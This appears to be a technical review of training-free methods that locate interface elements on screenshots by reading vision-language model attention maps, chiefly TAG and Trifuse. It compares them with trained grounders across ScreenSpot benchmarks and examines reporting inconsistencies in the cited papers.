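Suppose one head gives the image 2% of its attention, all in one region, and another gives it 60%, split 0.9 to 0.1 between two regions. Their entropies are 0 and 0.33, so the first head ranks higher and gets a weight of 0.58, against 0.42 for the second. But the first head adds only $0.58 \times 0.02$, or about 0.012, to the combined map, while the second adds $0.42 \times 0.6 \times 0.9$, or about 0.23, to its main region. The first head therefore takes one of the six places but has little effect on the click.

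This works only if at least one of the six heads is useful. Kang and colleagues also added the maps at their original strength, and choosing three heads by low entropy alone still did badly. Their test was harder because it required a box of roughly the right size, whereas Trifuse needs only a point. No one has run both methods on the same model and screenshots, so it is unclear how much Trifuse would gain from first removing heads that give the image little attention. Removing them is an obvious thing to try, given Kang and colleagues' results.

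### Fixed heads or a new choice each time

Choosing heads separately for each image works less well than using a fixed set, even when both criteria are applied. Kang and colleagues got 67.4% when they chose heads per image and 87.2% when they used the same three heads for every image. They explain that the criteria find a clear cluster of attention, but that the cluster may be unrelated to the text. On a single image, a head that attends to a bright but irrelevant object can rank above one that attends to the right object. Such accidents matter less when heads are chosen over 1,000 images.

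TAG and Trifuse both choose heads afresh for each input, and neither paper reports a version with fixed heads. The 20-point difference on photographs suggests that their scores may understate how much location information the attention contains. But the result might not carry over directly to TAG. Xu and colleagues chose heads per token because the best heads for one word were often poor for another. Kang and colleagues always read the last token, which has the same role in every input, so it makes sense that the same heads keep working. In TAG, the tokens are names of interface elements and vary from one screen to the next.

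With a few labelled examples, there is no need to rely on concentration as a stand-in for correctness. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, score each head by the attention it puts inside the labelled box:

$$\text{score}(k) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \sum_{j \in B} a_k(t, j).$$

Here $T$ is the set of text tokens they read, $B$ is the set of visual tokens that overlap the box, and $a_k(t,j)$ is head $k$'s attention from text token $t$ to visual token $j$. They average this score over a sample of photographs and keep the top 20 heads. With five to ten labelled photographs, they got nearly the same 20 heads as with 200.

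The high-scoring heads also sit in similar positions in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, which have different vision encoders but share a Qwen2.5 language model. If this holds for screenshots, choosing a fixed set of heads for a new model might take only a handful of labels, or none if someone has already examined a related model. Park and colleagues also tested the heads on other tasks, including counting and visual mathematics, but not on locating interface elements, so we don't yet know whether the same heads can find a toolbar icon.

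The choice of scoring rule matters as much as the number of examples, because different rules pick out different heads. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) compared three rules, including Kang and colleagues', on Qwen3-VL-8B and found that the top ten heads from each hardly overlapped.

### Does a word attend to the thing it names?

The evidence on which tokens work best makes it doubtful that an attention map links a word to an object. The row for "album" may peak at the album even if the model has not matched the two.

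Trifuse picks its one token by comparing each instruction token with every visual token. If $q_i$ and $v_j$ are their vectors, the score is

$$S(q_i) = \sum_{j} \mathbf{1}\left[\cos(q_i, v_j) > 0.5\right] \cos(q_i, v_j).$$

Cosine similarity reaches 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The score is a sum of these similarities, so it is higher for tokens that resemble many parts of the screen, although Ma and colleagues present a high score as a sign that the token is relevant to the target. A token with a similarity of 0.6 to 100 patches scores 60, while one with a similarity of 0.9 to the four patches of the right button scores 3.6. The rule therefore seems more likely to select a token with a general connection to the image than the name of a small element.

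Zhou and colleagues found something similar for GUI-AIMA, using a very similar score. For each instruction token, they add up its cosine similarities to all visual tokens, without a cut-off, using the vectors from every layer. The highest-scoring token was often not the most meaningful word in the instruction. They call such tokens visual-sink query tokens because the interaction with the image repeatedly concentrates on them.

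GUI-AIMA still uses the top one of these tokens, but only to decide how much weight each attention head gets. It takes the map itself from a special token that it adds. With the same training data, the model scored 42.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro with this weighting and 37.6% when all the instruction's tokens set the weights.

Ma and colleagues don't report which tokens Trifuse picked. The two scores are so similar that some of these tokens may well be function words or punctuation, in which case Trifuse's best result would come from tokens that don't name the target.

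That is plausible because a token's vector in the later layers contains much more than the word itself. In the instruction "View the new album of Jony J", the token "album" comes before the name and cannot attend to it. If the screen shows several albums, the row for "album" cannot identify the one the user wants. The final "J" can attend to the whole instruction, so its row can peak at the right album even though the letter means almost nothing by itself.

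The results for the last token fit this account. It scored 53.7% on ScreenSpot, only 4.8 points below the best-matching token, and did slightly better on mobile icons (62.0% against 60.2%). Kang and colleagues used only the last token for their results on photographs. Using all the tokens was clearly worse, probably because the early ones contain too little of the instruction to help locate the target.

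A correct peak therefore shows that information about the target's location is available at that token's position, but not that the model matched the word there with the object. TAG comes closer to matching word and object because it uses the attention from an element's name, which may also appear as text on the screen. Even then, that attention can reflect the whole instruction and not just the name.

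If the location builds up as the model processes the text, it may be even clearer in the answer than in the instruction. Park and colleagues compared rules for scoring heads by switching off the heads that each rule ranked highest and measuring the loss of accuracy. The choice between using the prompt's tokens and the answer's tokens mattered far more than how the rules added up the attention, and rules that used the answer's tokens were better at identifying the heads that the model needed.

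*Decoupling What from Where* (2026) reports image attention in a small model fine-tuned to locate interface elements. On 120 screens, the last prompt token put about 4% of its image attention near the target, compared with 2.6% by chance. The share was 10% to 11% at the point where the model predicts the vertical coordinate. The correct horizontal coordinate was already in the text by then and could have guided the attention, but the share was still about 9% when the model's own prediction replaced it.

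These figures come from one layer of a trained model, so they may not hold for an untuned one. Still, they raise the possibility that Trifuse, which takes its map from the instruction, reads the attention before the location is clearest.

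## How much do text recognition, icon captions and a second pass add?

On ScreenSpot, Trifuse's attention map alone finds 58.5% of the targets, and the complete method finds 81.1%. The difference comes from two more maps of the screen, a rule for combining all three, and a second look at an enlarged part of the screenshot. Ma and colleagues presented the method at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

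### Two maps made from words

PaddleOCR, the text recogniser, returns each piece of text on the screen with its box and a confidence between 0 and 1. Trifuse uses a text-embedding model to measure how similar the text is to the instruction, then multiplies this similarity by the confidence. Every patch the box touches gets this product. If PaddleOCR reads "Camera" with a confidence of 0.95 and the similarity is 0.9, each patch under the label gets about 0.86. Where boxes overlap, their values add up.

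The caption map works the same way, except that OmniParser finds the icons and describes each one in words. Trifuse then rescales all three maps to run from 0 to 1.

Taken literally, the paper's formulas compare each label and caption with only one instruction token, the one Trifuse selected for the attention map. That token may not name the target, which could explain why the text map by itself finds only 36.3% of targets even when they are text.

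### Rewarding agreement without losing single peaks

A plain average of the maps lets one noisy map pull the click away from the target, while multiplying them lets a zero in one map cancel a strong signal in the other two. Trifuse calculates a product and a weighted sum of peaks, then averages the two.

Let $a^s_j$ be the value of map $s$ at patch $j$, where $s$ is attention, text or captions. The first part, which Ma and colleagues call the consensus, is the product of the three values:

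$$M^{\text{cons}}_j = a^{\text{attn}}_j \times a^{\text{text}}_j \times a^{\text{cap}}_j.$$

The second part keeps only the peaks, meaning values above a threshold $\tau_s$. The threshold keeps roughly the top 20% of patches in the attention map, the top 10% in the text map and the top 25% in the caption map, and it never falls below 0.35. Each peak gets a confidence score that depends on how much support the other two maps give it at the same patch:

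$$c_{s,j} = \sigma\!\left(\alpha\,\frac{\sum_{s' \neq s} a^{s'}_j}{a^s_j + \varepsilon} - \beta\right), \qquad \alpha = 10,\ \beta = 2.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The confidence then sets the peak's weight, and the weighted peaks add up:

$$W_{s,j} = 1 + \lambda\,(2c_{s,j} - 1), \qquad M^{\text{single}}_j = \sum_{s} \mathbf{1}\left[a^s_j > \tau_s\right] W_{s,j}\, a^s_j.$$

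With $\lambda = 0.5$, the weight runs from about 0.62 for a peak with no support to almost 1.5 for a well-supported one. It equals 1 when the other two maps together reach a fifth of the peak's height. The final map is the average of the two parts:

$$M^{\text{final}}_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(M^{\text{cons}}_j + M^{\text{single}}_j\right).$$

Suppose the target is a Camera button, but attention is strongest on an unrelated icon. Take one patch on the button and one on the icon, with made-up values and all three thresholds set to 0.35.

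| Patch | Attention | Text | Captions | Plain average | Product | Weighted peaks | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera button | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.020 | 1.350 | 0.685 |
| Unrelated icon | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.367 | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.384 |

On the icon, only attention passes the threshold. The other maps add up to a tenth of the attention peak's height, so the confidence is $\sigma(10 \times 0.1 - 2)$, or about 0.27, and the weight is 0.77. On the button, attention and text both pass. Each has plenty of support, so both weights are close to 1.5 and the weighted peaks add up to about $1.5 \times 0.4 + 1.5 \times 0.5 = 1.35$. Trifuse therefore chooses the button, whereas the plain average would have chosen the icon.

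The product adds little compared with the weighted peaks. Even at a patch where all three maps equal 1, the product adds 1 and the weighted peaks add 4.5. Most of the increase in score when the maps agree therefore comes from the weighted peaks, which are meant to preserve peaks that appear in only one map. Ma and colleagues don't report results for the two parts separately.

The formulas also give a single peak only limited protection. An attention peak of 1.0 with no support from the other maps gets a final value of 0.31. If the text and caption maps are both 0.4 at some wrong patch, that patch gets 0.6 and outranks the peak. This could easily happen, because both maps depend on similarity to the same token and can make the same mistake. Ma and colleagues do show examples where only one map finds the target and the final map still peaks there, but the formulas allow this only when the other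 two maps don't agree strongly somewhere else.

Trifuse is sensitive to many settings, and eight of them, including the thresholds, belong to the combination rule. Ma and colleagues used the same values throughout, but they plotted sensitivity only to the number of tokens and heads.

### Looking again at a quarter of the screen

Trifuse takes the strongest patch from the first pass as a rough estimate of the target's position. It then crops a window around this patch from the original screenshot, at half the screenshot's width and height, enlarges it to the model's input size and runs again. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, the window is 960 by 540 pixels. It therefore still contains the target if the first estimate is off by up to 480 pixels horizontally and 270 vertically, at least away from the screen's edges.

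The second pass raises accuracy from 72.7% to 81.1% on ScreenSpot, from 9.2% to 18.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, and from 33.1% to 38.7% on OSWorld-G. The paper gives the ScreenSpot gain as 7.4 points, but the difference is 8.4.

Cropping can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. When Zhou and colleagues added a similar second step to GUI-AIMA, the step corrected 215 predictions on ScreenSpot-Pro but made 33 correct ones wrong. *PreView* (Hou and Xu, 2026) trained a small model to prepare crops and hints for an unchanged grounding model. Qwen3-VL-2B improved from 43.1% to 59.3% on ScreenSpot-Pro but fell from 91.4% to 86.0% on the easier ScreenSpot-v2. Trifuse gained on both benchmarks. It had more errors to correct on ScreenSpot-v2, and its crop keeps a quarter of the screen, compared with an eighth in PreView.

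### Separating the contributions

The figures below are click accuracy in percent on ScreenSpot, all with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL.

| Version | Text | Icons | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text map only | 36.3 | 5.0 | 22.1 |
| Caption map only | 29.8 | 22.9 | 26.7 |
| Attention map only | 66.5 | 48.7 | 58.5 |
| Plain average of the three | 78.5 | 43.4 | 63.3 |
| Fixed weights (0.6 attention, 0.2 each for the others) | 63.2 | 51.2 | 58.0 |
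| Trifuse's combination, one pass | 79.8 | 64.1 | 72.7 |
| Full Trifuse, two passes | 89.9 | 70.5 | 81.1 |

Averaging in the text and caption maps helps with text but lowers icon accuracy by 5.3 points. The text map is almost useless for icons, yet it makes up a third of the average. Captions are meant to help locate icons, but on their own they find fewer than a quarter of them. Ma and colleagues list the quality of icon captions as another limitation.

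The fixed-weights row looks doubtful. The same weights gave 78.7% accuracy on text targets in ScreenSpot-v2, 15.5 points higher than in this row, and the 144 items that differ between the two benchmarks can't easily explain the gap. The row is therefore weak evidence for Ma and colleagues' conclusion that fixed weights don't work.

The extra maps add 14.2 points to attention and the second pass adds another 8.4, but only if the attention-only row of the table used a single pass. The paper doesn't specify whether it did.

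The attention-only row seems to have used two passes. It comes from the same comparison as the plain average, and in that comparison the row for Trifuse's own combination is the two-pass result. The plain average also beats one-pass Trifuse on ScreenSpot-Pro, by 13.5% to 9.2%, and on OSWorld-G, by 33.6% to 33.1%. If the average used only one pass, it worked better than Trifuse's rule on the two harder benchmarks, which would undercut the paper's main argument. It is more likely that every row used two passes.

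In that case, the extra maps and the combination rule add 22.6 points to attention's score with the second pass held constant, and attention in a single pass would probably score below 58.5%. Most of this gain would come from the rule, since averaging the same three maps adds only 4.8 points. The comparisons of tokens and heads would also be affected, because their best result is the same 58.5%.

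The comparison's figure of 43.6% for the 3-billion-parameter Trifuse on OSWorld-G is almost certainly a mistake. The paper's main results and its test of the second pass both give 38.7%. The main results list 43.6% for the 7-billion-parameter version, so someone probably copied the wrong number. With 38.7%, Trifuse's advantage over the plain average shrinks from 10.0 points to 5.1.

### How much credit belongs to attention?

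The most useful missing test is Trifuse with the text and caption maps but no attention. The single-map scores allow a rough estimate of the result. Even if the text and caption maps never succeeded on the same item, picking the correct map every time would score only 48.8%. This isn't a strict limit, because a combined map can find targets that both miss, but it is far below Trifuse's 81.1%. Attention is therefore probably essential to Trifuse's score, although attention alone scores much lower.

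A method can score well without attention maps. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent*, drew numbered boxes around the text and icons on the screenshot and gave GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, the recognised text and icon descriptions. GPT-4V then chose a box by its number. It scored 73.0% on ScreenSpot this way, compared with 16.2% when it had to locate the target unaided.

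Ma and colleagues list OmniParser's 73.0% beside Trifuse's 81.1%, but the two averages are calculated differently. OmniParser's is the unweighted mean of the six combinations of platform and target type. Trifuse's average calculated this way is 79.8%, which reduces its lead from 8.1 points to 6.8. Its lead is largest on mobile icons (73.4% against 57.0%) and web icons (70.4% against 51.0%), while OmniParser with GPT-4V is slightly better on mobile and desktop text.

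The same kind of information therefore helps much more when a capable model reads it than when an embedding model compares it with one token. In Trifuse, the attention map may be making up for this crude matching, since it is the only one of the three maps that can reflect the whole instruction.

Some of Trifuse's gain from captions may come from OmniParser's training on interfaces. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned its detector on 67,000 web screenshots with labelled boxes and its caption model on 7,000 pairs of icons and descriptions. Replacing an off-the-shelf detector with the fine-tuned one raised their ScreenSpot score from 68.7% to 73.0%.

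The more recent *GUI-Lens* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets large gains from similar aids without reading attention. It gives a model the positions of recognised text and detected components, lets it choose a series of crops, and asks it to check its choices. On ScreenSpot-Pro, this raised GPT-5.5 from 74.8% to 87.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 from 57.4% to 82.3%. These scores aren't comparable with Trifuse's because the models are far stronger than the one used there.

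Trifuse's additions help much less when the attention map is already good. Ma and colleagues replaced the base model with GUI-Actor or GUI-AIMA, both trained grounders, and kept the rest of the method, including the second pass. The additions raised accuracy by 0.1 to 3.0 points across the four benchmarks.

On the harder screens, GUI-AIMA gained less from Trifuse than from Zhou and colleagues' own second step, which is simpler and uses no text or caption map. The version tested with Trifuse scores 49.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro by itself, 51.3% with Trifuse and 57.0% with the second step. On OSWorld-G, the same model rises from 58.3% to 58.4% with Trifuse and to 63.8% with the second step. Zhou and colleagues crop to 616 pixels, which is much tighter than half of a large screen, so the crop may explain part of the difference. The weaker text and caption maps may also pull a well-trained attention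 map off target.

### Using attention only to choose where to look

In *Zoom to Essence*, ZoomUI uses attention to choose a crop and takes the final location from the coordinates the model writes. The model first rewrites the instruction as a visual description, such as "a gray camera icon" for "take a screenshot". While the model writes coordinates for that element, ZoomUI takes the attention from a layer about 70% of the way through the network and finds the 784 by 784 pixel window that receives the most. It crops and enlarges this window, repeats the process for up to three rounds, and clicks the centre of the last box the model writes. The attention map can be much less precise than in TAG or Trifuse because it only has to get the target inside the window. On ScreenSpot-Pro, ZoomUI scores 40.2% with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and 52.8% with the 7-billion-parameter version, compared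 with 16.9% and 20.4% without the zoom. The choice of region matters, because the larger model scores only 18.1% when the crops follow attention from prefill, which is worse than without zooming. The tests include no version that crops around the model's first written box, so they don't show that attention is the best guide. ZoomClick crops around the model's own predictions, and in Hou and Xu's comparison it raises UI-Venus-7B, a trained grounder, from 50.3% to 65.7% on the same benchmark.

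## How does the accuracy compare with trained grounders?

When Xu and colleagues published TAG in December 2024, it was roughly as accurate as the trained grounders they compared it with. Trained models have since become far more accurate than both TAG and Trifuse, especially on high-resolution professional software.

### TAG against the models of 2024

The two main trained grounders in the comparison were SeeClick, which has 9.6 billion parameters and was fine-tuned from the general-purpose Qwen-VL-Chat, and CogAgent, which has 18 billion. TAG's base model has 8.5 billion. The accuracy figures are percentages of correct answers, and a dash means Xu and colleagues give no result.

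| Test | Task | TAG | SeeClick | CogAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot | Find the element for an instruction | 54.8 | 53.4 | 47.4 |
| OCG | Find an exact piece of text on a web page | 84.5 | 60.2 | – |
| Mind2Web | Click the right element at one step of a web task | 24.3 | 24.3 | – |
| VisualWebBench | Find a described element on a web page | 87.4 | 41.6 (multiple choice) | – |

TAG's lead on ScreenSpot, the most general of the four tests, is small. The lead comes entirely from text targets, since SeeClick did better on icons on all three platforms.

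TAG's 24-point lead on OCG is much larger, but the test is narrow. Each query is the exact text of its target, so the model doesn't have to work out what a user wants. This suits a method that reads attention from a word to the same word on the screen. Some of the targets aren't interface elements, because the text-recognition service used for the test also picks up words inside pictures.

TAG's strong base model also accounts for much of the OCG result. Xu and colleagues applied TAG to Qwen-VL-Chat, the model SeeClick was built from. With that base model, TAG found 10.2% of the targets on OCG's 4:3 screenshots, far fewer than SeeClick's 56.6%. With its usual base model, TAG found 82.6%.

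Mind2Web tests single steps of longer tasks. The version of SeeClick in this comparison had further training on Mind2Web's training set. It did better than TAG on new tasks from websites in that set (28.3% against 25.4%), but TAG did better on unfamiliar kinds of website (26.8% against 23.2%). This pattern is consistent with training helping less as the screens become less familiar. Both methods chose the wrong element about three times out of four.

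The VisualWebBench comparison is the least fair. TAG had to locate the element, whereas SeeClick (41.6%) and Claude Sonnet (68.8%) had to choose among seven labelled boxes. TAG's base model scored 17.2% when it chose a label and 78.4% when it wrote a bounding box, so SeeClick's score is poor evidence of how well it locates elements.

### One set of scores, two averages

Ma and colleagues list TAG's accuracy on ScreenSpot as 57.5% instead of 54.8%, although they give the same six scores for the combinations of platform and target type. The lower figure is the plain mean of those scores, and the higher figure is their mean weighted by the number of items in each combination.

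The item counts confirm this, because every percentage that Xu and colleagues report for TAG and SeeClick matches a whole number of correct clicks. ScreenSpot's 1,272 items are divided into six groups, with the sizes shown below.

| Group | Items | TAG correct | SeeClick correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile text | 273 | 241 | 213 |
| Mobile icons | 229 | 67 | 119 |
| Desktop text | 194 | 160 | 140 |
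| Desktop icons | 140 | 40 | 42 |
| Web text | 230 | 163 | 128 |
| Web icons | 206 | 60 | 67 |
| Total | 1,272 | 731 | 709 |

Weighted by items, TAG scores 57.5% (731 correct clicks) and SeeClick scores 55.7% (709). This weighting raises both scores because text items, which are easier for both models, make up more than half of the benchmark. Trifuse's 81.1% is also weighted by items, so the comparable figure for TAG is 57.5%.

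TAG's accuracy is comparable to SeeClick's, but the counts are not enough to conclude that it is better. TAG got 83 more text items right than SeeClick and 61 fewer icon items, a net lead of 22. This means that one model was right and the other wrong on at least 144 items, and a lead of 22 among that many is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

### The gap in 2025 and 2026

The next table compares TAG and Trifuse with newer trained models. Like TAG, GUI-Actor and GUI-AIMA use attention to choose where to click, but they are first trained on labelled screenshots. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a model designed for interfaces, appears in *What Happens Before Decoding?* (May 2026).

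The other two models are from autumn 2026. *Seg2Click* (2026) trains a model to mark the clickable area pixel by pixel. *BiGrounder* (2026) trains a model to map instructions to elements and elements to instructions. The figures are click accuracy in percent. "Refined" marks a version of OSWorld-G with clearer instructions.

| Model | Trained for grounding? | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G |
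|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAG | No | 51.2 | 3.0 | 25.3 |
| Trifuse 3B | No | 82.6 | 18.9 | 38.7 |
| Trifuse 7B | No | 86.9 | 29.7 | 43.6 |
| GUI-Actor-3B | Yes | 91.0 | 42.2 | 54.6 |
| GUI-Actor-7B | Yes | 92.1 | 44.6 | 56.6 |
| GUI-AIMA-3B | Yes | 92.1 | 53.8 | 62.8 (refined) |
| GUI-AIMA-3B, two passes | Yes | – | 61.5 | 68.1 (refined) |
| Seg2Click-9B | Yes | 94.1 | 55.2 | – |
| BiGrounder on Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 92.0 | 65.7 | 68.0 (refined) |
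| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | Yes | – | 77.8 | 65.8 |

On ScreenSpot-v2, Trifuse 7B misses 13.1% of the targets, while UI-Venus-72B, the best trained model in a comparison by Fu and colleagues, misses 4.7%. Although their accuracies look fairly close, the difference would matter for an agent that needs many correct clicks in a row. The gap is much wider on ScreenSpot-Pro, where GUI-Owl-1.5-8B finds more than two and a half times as many targets as Trifuse 7B. *What Happens Before Decoding?* raises GUI-Owl's score further, to 80.1%, by cropping the screenshot and adding a second, attention-guided prefill.

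TAG's three scores in this table come from Ma and colleagues and may understate the method's accuracy. TAG got 731 items right on ScreenSpot but only about 651 (51.2%) on ScreenSpot-v2. The two benchmarks differ in 144 items, so more than half of those would have had to change from right to wrong, even though the changes were meant to fix errors. A more likely explanation is that Ma and colleagues' version of TAG worked less well than the original. Xu and colleagues left some steps unexplained, so a second team could easily have built the method differently.

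### Comparing methods on the same base model

Trifuse and GUI-Actor provide the cleanest comparison, because both start from Qwen2.5-VL at the same two sizes. With the 3-billion-parameter model, GUI-Actor leads by 8.4 points on ScreenSpot-v2, 23.3 on ScreenSpot-Pro and 15.9 on OSWorld-G. With the 7-billion-parameter model, its lead shrinks to 5.2, 14.9 and 13.0 points. Trifuse gains more from the larger model than GUI-Actor does, perhaps because GUI-Actor's training had already corrected many of the smaller model's weaknesses.

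These gaps probably understate the effect of training, since Trifuse also uses a second pass, a text recogniser and icon captions. Its attention map alone scores 54.7% on ScreenSpot-v2 and 8.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro with the smaller model. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 45,000 examples and averaged the attention from all instruction tokens and all heads, which scored 86.9% and 37.5%. Their full design, with a special token and weighted heads, reached 89.5% and 43.4% with the same examples. Before training, averaging over all heads scored 9.2% and 3.6%, even with the best-matching token. A modest amount of training therefore improves the map far more than any known rule for choosing tokens and heads.

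A trained model may need few labels to match Trifuse. UI-R1, another 3-billion-parameter model in Ma and colleagues' tables, was trained with reinforcement learning on only 136 images. It scores 85.4% on ScreenSpot-v2 and 17.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 82.6% and 18.9% for Trifuse 3B. So the saving in labelled data, one of the main arguments for training-free methods, can be quite small. Training-free methods are still useful when nobody can retrain the model.

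Trifuse beats some models that had much more training. On ScreenSpot, its 3-billion-parameter version scores 81.1%, compared with 73.3% for UGround-7B, which was trained on 1.3 million images. But a later version of UGround scores 86.3%, according to Zhou and colleagues.

Two of Ma and colleagues' other comparisons seem to rest on mislabelled rows:

- They list GUI-G2-7B, a model trained by reinforcement learning, at 25.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which would put Trifuse 7B ahead of it. Zhou and colleagues give that score to the 3-billion-parameter version. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MHVF*, measured 48.3% for the larger one.
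- Their ScreenSpot scores for GUI-Actor match, in all six groups, the ones that Zhou and colleagues give for versions built on the older Qwen2-VL. The Qwen2.5-VL versions score 88.4% and 89.9%, not 86.5% and 88.3%. If Ma and colleagues combined Trifuse with the newer versions, it added only 1.1 and 0.6 points on ScreenSpot instead of the 3.0 and 2.2 they report.

### Other differences between the rows

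Even a correctly copied score depends on how the evaluators ran the model. The base models in the table also span about two years of rapid progress, and some newer ones hardly need separate training for grounding. *BiGrounder* reports that Qwen3.5-9B scores 65.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro before BiGrounder training and 65.7% after. The score before training is already more than twice Trifuse 7B's, so much of the gap between Trifuse and the newest entries in the table reflects better base models. This problem affects the comparison with GUI-Owl but not the one with GUI-Actor.

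Input resolution matters most on ScreenSpot-Pro. TAG's base model accepts images of up to 1,344 by 1,344 pixels, or 1.8 megapixels. A 3840 by 2160 screenshot has 8.3 megapixels, so it must be shrunk to about a fifth of its pixels. In Fu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 accepted up to 10.24 megapixels and Gemma-4-31B only about 0.65. Gemma clicked correctly on 7.5% of ScreenSpot-Pro items from the full screenshot, but on 69.5% when it could examine enlarged crops. TAG's 3.0% may therefore be due as much to image size as to its use of attention. Nobody has reported TAG's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro with crops or with a base model that accepts larger images.

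Resolution may also explain why Seg2Click-9B scores lower than expected. It starts from a Qwen3.5 model of the same size as the one in *BiGrounder*, yet after training it scores 10 points lower on ScreenSpot-Pro than *BiGrounder* reports for the untrained model. The two papers may have used different image sizes or prompts, but training the model to mark areas could also have reduced its accuracy.

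A second, zoomed-in pass also affects the comparison, adding 7.7 points to GUI-AIMA's score on ScreenSpot-Pro. Trifuse's scores already include such a pass, so its 18.9% with the 3-billion-parameter model is best compared with GUI-AIMA's two-pass 61.5%, not its single-pass 53.8%. The number of passes isn't always clear from the papers. Fu and colleagues list MAI-UI-8B, another trained grounder, at 65.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, while *What Happens Before Decoding?* lists it at 70.9%. The second paper's own run with a zoom step gave 69.6%, so the 70.9% probably includes zooming too.

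### Which OSWorld-G?

OSWorld-G has an original version and a refined version with more explicit instructions. Chen and colleagues tested the same five models on both. The figures are click accuracy in percent.

| Model | Trained for grounding? | Original | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | No | 30.7 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No | 33.9 | 38.7 |
| GTA1-7B | Yes | 55.1 | 67.6 |
| GUI-G2-7B | Yes | 52.0 | 61.3 |
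| UI-Venus-Ground-7B | Yes | 54.1 | 63.1 |

The refined instructions add about 5 to 6 points for the untrained models and 9 to 13 for the trained ones. Comparing a trained grounder's score on the refined instructions with Trifuse's score on the original ones therefore exaggerates the gap.

It isn't always clear which version a score refers to. Zhou and colleagues label their whole table as refined, but it probably mixes refined and original scores. Its GUI-Actor scores match those Ma and colleagues list for the original. Its 67.7% for GTA1-7B matches Chen and colleagues' refined result, while its 31.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is closer to Chen and colleagues' original result. If GUI-AIMA's 62.8% is a refined score and the model benefits as much as the three trained models above, its original score would be between 50% and 54%, still at least 11 points higher than Trifuse 3B's.

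Papers also differ in how they treat the 54 items with no target on the screen. Fu and colleagues leave them out. Trifuse gets all of them wrong, while GUI-Owl-1.5-8B gets 42.6% right. Excluding them would raise Trifuse 7B's score from 43.6% to about 48%.

### Training-free methods that keep written coordinates

Some methods leave the model unchanged but let it write coordinates and look at the screen more than once. MHVF, from Chen and colleagues, has the model propose several locations, zoom in on each, and judge whether the element it has circled fits the instruction. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MHVF scores 53.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 29.7% for Trifuse and 44.6% for GUI-Actor on the same base model. With GPT-5.5, GUI-Lens, which lets the model choose a series of crops, reaches 87.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 96.8% on ScreenSpot-v2, higher than any trained model in the table above.

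The lack of training therefore doesn't fully explain why Trifuse trails. However, MHVF uses far more computation, generating up to 29 separate outputs for one screenshot, while Trifuse runs the model twice. On the original OSWorld-G, which has smaller screens, MHVF scores 52.0%, only 8.4 points above Trifuse with the 7-billion-parameter model (43.6%) and below GUI-Actor (56.6%). *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026), which also focuses the model on selected regions at test time, reports 75.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 77.8% on OSWorld-G.

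The strongest general-purpose models may soon make even this extra work unnecessary. Fu and colleagues tested direct clicks from eight such models, including GPT-6.1-Sol, on a sample of 100 ScreenSpot-Pro items. The models hit between 1% and 96% of the targets, each using whichever of four coordinate formats suited it best.

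## Does attention locate targets better than the coordinates the same model writes?

Attention locates far more targets than written coordinates do in TAG's model, but the written coordinates are probably much better in Qwen2.5-VL, the model behind Trifuse. Comparing the two methods within the same model tests whether a model can encode an element's location and still fail to write the correct coordinates.

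### The gain in MiniCPM

When Xu and colleagues asked MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 to write a bounding box for each ScreenSpot target, it scored 36.0%, against 54.8% for TAG. Both prompts also asked for a description of the element, so the description can't explain the difference.

Converting the percentages to correct clicks shows where the gain came from.

| Platform | Items | Written box correct | TAG correct | Difference |
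|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile | 502 | 142 | 308 | 166 |
| Desktop | 334 | 138 | 200 | 62 |
| Web | 436 | 196 | 223 | 27 |
| Total | 1,272 | 476 | 731 | 255 |

Attention therefore located the target on at least 255 items where the written box missed it. The number is higher if the written box was right on any items where attention was wrong.

Phone screenshots account for almost two-thirds of the gain. On web text, TAG led by only eight items. TAG also beat the base model on Mind2Web, choosing the right element in 24.3% of steps, compared with 15.7% for the base model.

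### Why the shape of the screen matters

Phones have taller, narrower screens than the other platforms. OCG, the text-locating test, isolates this difference with its ten crop shapes. The figures are click accuracy in percent.

| Width to height | Items | Written box | TAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:4 | 1,030 | 17.2 | 86.1 |
| 9:21 | 2,066 | 13.6 | 80.3 |
| 9:19 | 2,320 | 15.9 | 80.2 |
| 1:2 | 2,441 | 21.4 | 84.8 |
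| 9:16 | 2,811 | 31.0 | 84.7 |
| 4:3 | 3,797 | 80.2 | 82.6 |
| 16:9 | 2,904 | 84.6 | 86.6 |
| 2:1 | 2,602 | 81.1 | 87.9 |
| 21:9 | 2,267 | 77.2 | 83.9 |
| 4:1 | 1,489 | 59.2 | 88.0 |

TAG's accuracy stays between 80% and 88% at every crop shape. The boxes the model writes are nearly as accurate at 4:3 and 16:9 but miss most of the text in tall crops. Both methods had to find the same words in the same crops, so harder text alone can't explain the gap. The problem must lie between finding the words and writing their coordinates.

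Part of the difficulty may come from the number format. MiniCPM learned to write coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1,000 in each direction, whatever the image's shape. Ten units cover 9 pixels across and 21 down in a crop 900 pixels wide and 2,100 tall, but 12 across and 9 down in a crop 1,200 pixels wide and 900 tall. The same distance on the screen therefore corresponds to different numbers in crops of different shapes, and the model has to learn this from examples. An attention map needs no such conversion, because each value belongs to a patch with a known position.

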